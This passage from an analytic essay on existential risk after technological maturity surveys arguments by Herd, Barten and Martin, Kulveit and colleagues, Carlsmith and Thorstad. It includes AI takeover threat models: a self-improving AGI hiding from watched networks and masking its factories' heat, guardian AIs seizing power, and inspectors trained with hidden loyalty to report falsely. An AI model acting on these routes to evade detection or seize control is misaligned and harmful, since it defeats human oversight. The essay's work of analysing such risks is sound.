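A ban on dangerous AI has to work in every century after technological maturity, and the means to break it will always be available, because anyone can look up how to build a superintelligent system. Someone might build a misaligned one by mistake, or build an obedient one and order it to attack. If such attempts can succeed, AI adds to *r*, the risk per century after the transition, as well as to *q*, the risk of the transition itself. AI could also add to *r* even if nobody breaks the ban, if the systems that guard the world turned against people or if competition slowly left people with no influence.

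### An attacker that hides and grows

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, assumes that researchers learn to make AI do what it is told. He expects the first AGIs to take orders from the people who run the projects, partly because obedience looks easier to achieve than good values and partly because those people like power. He doubts that these people will carry out a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from building AGI. They would probably have to hack rival projects to sabotage them and then monitor the world closely, which could start a nuclear war. More and more people would therefore command an AGI that can improve itself, until one of them told it to hide, improve itself and take over.

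Such an AGI would avoid the networks its enemies were watching. It would build factories that could build more factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and use them to become more intelligent and develop weapons. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others. In his version, the game is played only once and the number of players keeps growing. He thinks the first to abandon restraint would probably win. His examples of attacks range from drone strikes on rival data centres to redirecting asteroids and making the Sun explode, which nobody knows how to do. He notes that Byrnes reached similar conclusions but focused on attacks soon after uncontrolled AI appears, especially ones that trigger a full nuclear exchange.

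The main reply is that defenders start with far more and can grow exponentially too. Suppose they have *R* times as much industry as the attacker. If the attacker's industry doubles every *a* years and theirs doubles every *d* years, the attacker catches up after

log₂(*R*) / (1/*a* − 1/*d*)

years, provided that *a* is smaller than *d*. Take an attacker who starts with a 100-tonne factory that doubles every year, and defenders with a trillion tonnes of machinery. If the defenders also double every year, the attacker never catches up. If they double every two years, they stay ahead for 66 years, and if they don't grow at all, for 33.

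At technological maturity, the defenders may have stopped growing because they already use everything they can reach. That helps the attacker, but it also leaves the attacker less unclaimed material to grow on and fewer unwatched places.

Hidden factories also have to get rid of their heat. Suppose the attacker buries them in an icy body 200 kilometres across, as far from the Sun as Pluto. Sunlight delivers about 27 gigawatts to that body. If building machinery releases 100 million joules per kilogram, the figure Freitas considers likely for replicators, the factories would roughly double the body's heat output once they weighed 10 million tonnes. With Drexler's theoretical figure of 0.1 million joules per kilogram, they could reach 10 billion tonnes before doubling it.

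| Weight of the factories when defenders notice | Defenders' advantage | Time until the factories catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tonnes | 100 million to 1 | 27 years |
| 10 million tonnes | 100,000 to 1 | 17 years |
| 10 billion tonnes | 100 to 1 | 7 years |
| 1 trillion tonnes | none | none |

A ship travelling at 100 kilometres per second would need about two years to get there, so defenders who measured the heat of every such body would have time to act. But if the factories doubled every month, an attacker using the more efficient design would catch up about ten months after the heat became noticeable, so the defenders would need weapons stationed nearby.

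These figures assume that the attacker has to match the defenders before striking. A pathogen or a small quantity of replicators might do terrible harm much earlier. The outcome therefore depends on how long the attacker can hide and how much damage a small force can do. The defenders' superior resources help only once they have found the attacker.

One of Herd's readers objected that if whoever attacks first can win, a well-meaning group could win by moving first, so a pivotal act would be feasible after all. Herd answered that even a successful act could be bloody, so decent people would delay and the worst person might act before them. Another reader thought that only biotechnology comes close to favouring attack as strongly as Herd's argument needs.

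Herd acknowledges that nuclear-armed states have survived a similar standoff so far, though with only nine participants. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could coexist for a while "but not indefinitely", unless the AI systems find ways to cooperate that nobody has thought of. He hopes the first governments to have AGI will agree to stop anyone else from developing it, share its benefits widely and use their own systems to enforce the agreement.

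### Rules that bind only the defender

Even defenders with better technology may not be free to use it. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) argue that a defensive AI would have to obey the law because its owners are liable for what it does. An attacking AI could break into computers, pay accomplices with stolen money and ignore borders.

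They compare the legal position of different defenders. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few rights elsewhere. Police can act only within their own territory, and only after somebody breaks the law. An army can act abroad, but doing so may start a war, and it usually can't act against its own citizens. A secret service has more freedom until somebody discovers what it has done. A "sovereign" AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do anything the constitution allowed.

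If an AI could gain control without breaking any law, for example by persuading people, the police would have no grounds to stop it. Its owner might not want to stop it either. Barten and Martin expect some people to want their own AI to take over because they think it would govern better.

Lawful defenders have their own advantages, including public trust, large budgets and the cooperation of the authorities. A civilisation could also change the legal limits on them long before it reached maturity, since physics doesn't impose those limits. But Barten and Martin warn that looser rules could be dangerous or make people's lives worse.

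They also propose a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in one domain, such as biology or hacking, and that win is enough for a takeover. This is almost true by definition, but it exposes a weakness in layered defence. Suppose there are six domains, each protected by three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks. An attacker who tries all six gets through about 0.6% of the time. If one domain has no working defence, the attacker gets through every time, however many layers protect the other five.

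Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly offence-dominant today and computer security as moderately so. They call these ratings speculative, and they used AI to help write parts of the analysis. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, so AI could threaten humanity even if researchers solved alignment. In a comment on their analysis, Herd argued that such defences might hold off AGI for months or years but would not stop a superintelligence that could invent new strategies. This objection is weaker at maturity, when both sides already know nearly every feasible weapon.

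### Guardians who seize power

Every remedy for hidden attackers gives enormous power to whoever controls it. The operator of the sensors could watch everyone, and the commander of the shield could turn it against the people it protects. A misaligned AI might misuse this power by itself, or a small group of people might do so with AI that obeyed them perfectly.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even autocrats have needed some popular support, because states rely on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A coup can fail if soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated soldiers would refuse only if somebody had designed them to.

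Automation also makes plots easier to keep secret. Suppose each conspirator has an independent 1% chance of giving the plot away. A coup that needs 1,000 people has about a one in 23,000 chance of staying secret, while one that needs five people and an automated army has a 95% chance.

States might build such armies even if they understood the danger. Shulman told Patel that, without agreements the major powers could trust, a state that held back would be helpless against a rival that had automated its industry and army.

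Better physical defences could make a seizure of power more harmful by making it permanent. A shield that stops every missile also stops anyone who comes to free the people inside. Monitors that can find a few grams of replicators can also find a rebel's workshop, and a population that can't build dangerous weapons has little to fight with.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could cancel the benefit of the defences. Suppose outside attacks carry a 0.5% risk of existential catastrophe per century, and the guardians have a 1% chance per century of seizing power, but only one such tyranny in 1,000 lasts forever. The total risk is about 0.501%. New defences then cut the risk from outside attack to 0.001%. If they also make every tyranny permanent, the total rises to about 1%. In this example, the defences reduce the total risk only if more than half of the tyrannies still eventually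 fall.

This applies to some defences more than others. Air filters, germ-killing lamps and a habitat's ability to change its orbit protect people without giving anyone control over them, which fits Buterin's aim of protection without a central authority. But these defences can't find a hidden factory or stop a distant settlement from starting vacuum decay, so they would be enough only if no weapon required policing.

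Where policing is necessary, people could divide control of it, and engineers could design automated soldiers to refuse unconstitutional orders. Both safeguards depend on whoever designs and updates the systems. If one company trained every soldier and every inspector, it could give them all the same hidden loyalty, and the inspectors would report that nothing was wrong. The people dividing control would therefore need separate suppliers and tests they could understand for themselves, as they would for AI advisers.

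### Whether good values can compete

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values might still lose if nobody attacks and every AI is loyal to its owner. He separates the work people do from the values that direct it. For example, someone who is bad at fighting can hire a guard to protect their children. He thinks human labour probably won't be able to compete with machines in the long run, but that machines could still work for human values.

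Competition can then go wrong in two ways, which he thinks writers too often confuse. One is a race that harms everyone in it. For example, two civilisations might burn most of their resources trying to reach distant galaxies first. Since both would have preferred to go slowly, an agreement could solve the problem if each could trust the other to keep it.

The other problem arises when some values give the agents who hold them a competitive advantage. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else could not copy that strategy without destroying what they cared about, so Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption would fail. They also could not get the locust to slow down by offering it a deal, because it wants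 only to expand as fast as possible.

A small difference in speed can matter a great deal over long distances. Suppose a civilisation spreads at half the speed of light, and locusts leave from the same place 10,000 years later but travel 1% faster. The locusts overtake it after about 500,000 light years, before it reaches Andromeda. With a head start of 10 million years, the civilisation stays ahead for about 500 million light years. A civilisation that stops to think about what it values uses up part of its head start.

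Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages for good agents. They may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that they would not accept. Careless agents might win because they don't stop to ask whether they are making a mistake. He adds that liberal societies have done well for about a century, but only a small sample of possible political systems was tried in that time.

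A commenter on the talk replied that there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space. On that view, leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours defence. Even if they are right, strong defences protect only places already settled, and locusts could still claim the rest first.

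He also warns against assuming that a universe of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, which might require high intelligence, and any sufficiently intelligent mind might be conscious, though nobody understands consciousness well enough to know. He still thinks the outcome could be terrible, and that the best futures probably require people to prevent some kinds of competition.

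That could mean banning the creation of locusts, or limiting settlement, reproduction and military growth. A narrow ban on locusts would leave most people free, but the pressure towards such values could return within any group. People who first wanted power for some other purpose might come to want it for its own sake, and those who did might grow faster. An authority that watched for this would have to judge people's motives as well as their weapons. Carlsmith finds this kind of control frightening and doubts that it would work.

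### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues describe a more ordinary way for people to lose control. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because they need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would have less reason to train people, and governments that taxed AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters.

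Culture has also depended on people to carry it. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do, but AI systems could keep spreading such a belief without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example of culture carried by machines in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the example shows only that such patterns can spread.

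People might not notice their loss of influence, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people start with 60% of all income, and their income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years, they have 2.7 times their original income but only 1.4% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live.

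Each institution could weaken the others. Voters might want to protect human jobs, for example, but the companies that gained most from replacing people could use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process, and that making each AI follow its designer's intentions would not be enough.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises two such accounts for assuming that progress in AI will be uninterrupted. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast, because wars, shortages or political resistance could interrupt progress before machines replaced people. It matters less for a civilisation at technological maturity, where by definition machines can already do nearly any work.

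A stronger reply is that people can keep their influence through ownership. If they own the machines and the machines obey them, they don't need to earn wages. Governments could give every citizen a share that nobody could sell, and treaties could stop countries from competing to weaken human control. AI systems might enforce those treaties reliably, as they would in the agreements between armies that MacAskill describes.

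People's ownership depends on institutions that no longer need them. A government may respect the property of people who contribute nothing to its power, but it has to keep choosing to do so for centuries. Using AI to enforce property rights makes them more durable, but it also creates another guardian that people have to trust. Once growth ends, whatever share people still have may last. Gradual disempowerment is therefore mainly a danger of the transition, and it adds to the later risk only if rulers can still take people's share away.

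### Whether the risk falls at all

Most hopes for the distant future depend on the assumption that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Writers call this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that those who think present risk is high have given little reason to expect it to fall that far. In a shorter version for the Practical Ethics blog, he calls the hypothesis "unlikely to be true".

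He starts with a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and the risk per century is always *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk stays constant, the future has an expected value of four centuries at a risk of 20% per century and 999 centuries at 0.1%. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth only *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, whatever the starting risk. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, because those who survive this century face the same danger in the next.

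He then supposes that a dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and that afterwards the risk drops to a lower level *s*. Cutting this century's risk by *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*) / *s*.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, and it is always less than one century. The second part is the better chance of reaching the safe period. With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the total in centuries is:

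| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reduction is worth 160 centuries only if the risk falls 2,000-fold within two centuries, to 0.01% per century, and then stays that low for a very long time. At that rate, humanity would last about a million years on average. Thorstad compares a long dangerous period to having a 20% chance of dying every day for a year. Someone who faced that danger for only a weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but someone who faced it for a year would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

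Thorstad examines several reasons to expect the fall in risk and finds them too weak. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a united whole. But a country with 5% of the world's people already has reason to protect them, so he reckons unity could make existential risk at most 20 times as important to its government, far less than 2,000 times.

Another argument comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled existential risk as proportional to

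*C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*,

where *C* is the amount people consume, *H* is the amount they spend on safety in a broad sense, and *ε* and *β* measure how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should move resources into safety until the risk heads towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that technology, more than consumption, drives the risks that worry people most, and that safety research can create dangers too. A system for deflecting asteroids, for instance, could also direct one at the Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources optimally, while each country would prefer others to pay for a safety that benefits everyone.

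Settling space would protect against natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk from those at only about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks together. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence that had conquered the Earth. He accepts that settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they would come too late to keep the dangerous period short.

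One of Thorstad's objections is that if new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. This objection should no longer apply at technological maturity. Little new technology remains to be developed near the physical limits, so it should stop raising the risk, though the risk could still level off at 1% or more.

In a footnote, he also sets aside the argument that matters most for AI, the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under one authority that can manage every risk. He leaves it out because it raises too many questions for a single paper. His objections to wisdom, wealth and space settlement therefore don't show that aligned AI would fail to make the world safe, but they leave the hopeful view heavily dependent on AI. A one in 10,000 chance per century that the guardians seized permanent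 power would account for the whole 0.01%.

Uncertainty about the later risk partly supports the optimists. As with the 1,000 civilisations of which 100 were very safe, a 10% chance that the risk settles at a very low level gives humanity about a 10% chance of lasting, even if the average risk makes survival look hopeless. Someone who thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false can therefore still expect much of the future's value to come from the possibility that it is true. But they need a reason to give that possibility a substantial probability, and Thorstad complains that the hypothesis's supporters haven't supplied one.

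### Which dangers belong to AI

We can separate the dangers that come from AI itself from political dangers that AI makes worse by imagining that every AI does exactly what its owner intends.

| Danger | If every AI obeyed its owner | If there were no advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI hides and builds an army | disappears | disappears |
| A person orders an AI to do the same | remains | much harder |
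| The AI that guards the world seizes power | disappears | disappears |
| People turn the guards against the population | remains | remains, but they need many helpers |
| Institutions stop needing people | remains | mostly disappears |
| Agents that value only growth crowd out the rest | remains | remains, but more slowly |

Of these dangers, only a misaligned AI that hides, or that turns on the people it guards, is a failure of alignment. Researchers could in principle remove that risk by learning to build and check trustworthy systems, though someone would still have to stop others from building untrustworthy ones. The other dangers depend on who gives the orders, what those people want and whether they need anyone else's consent, so better alignment would not remove them. It could even increase the danger of a coup, because an army that never disobeys is more useful to a would-be dictator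 than one that might.
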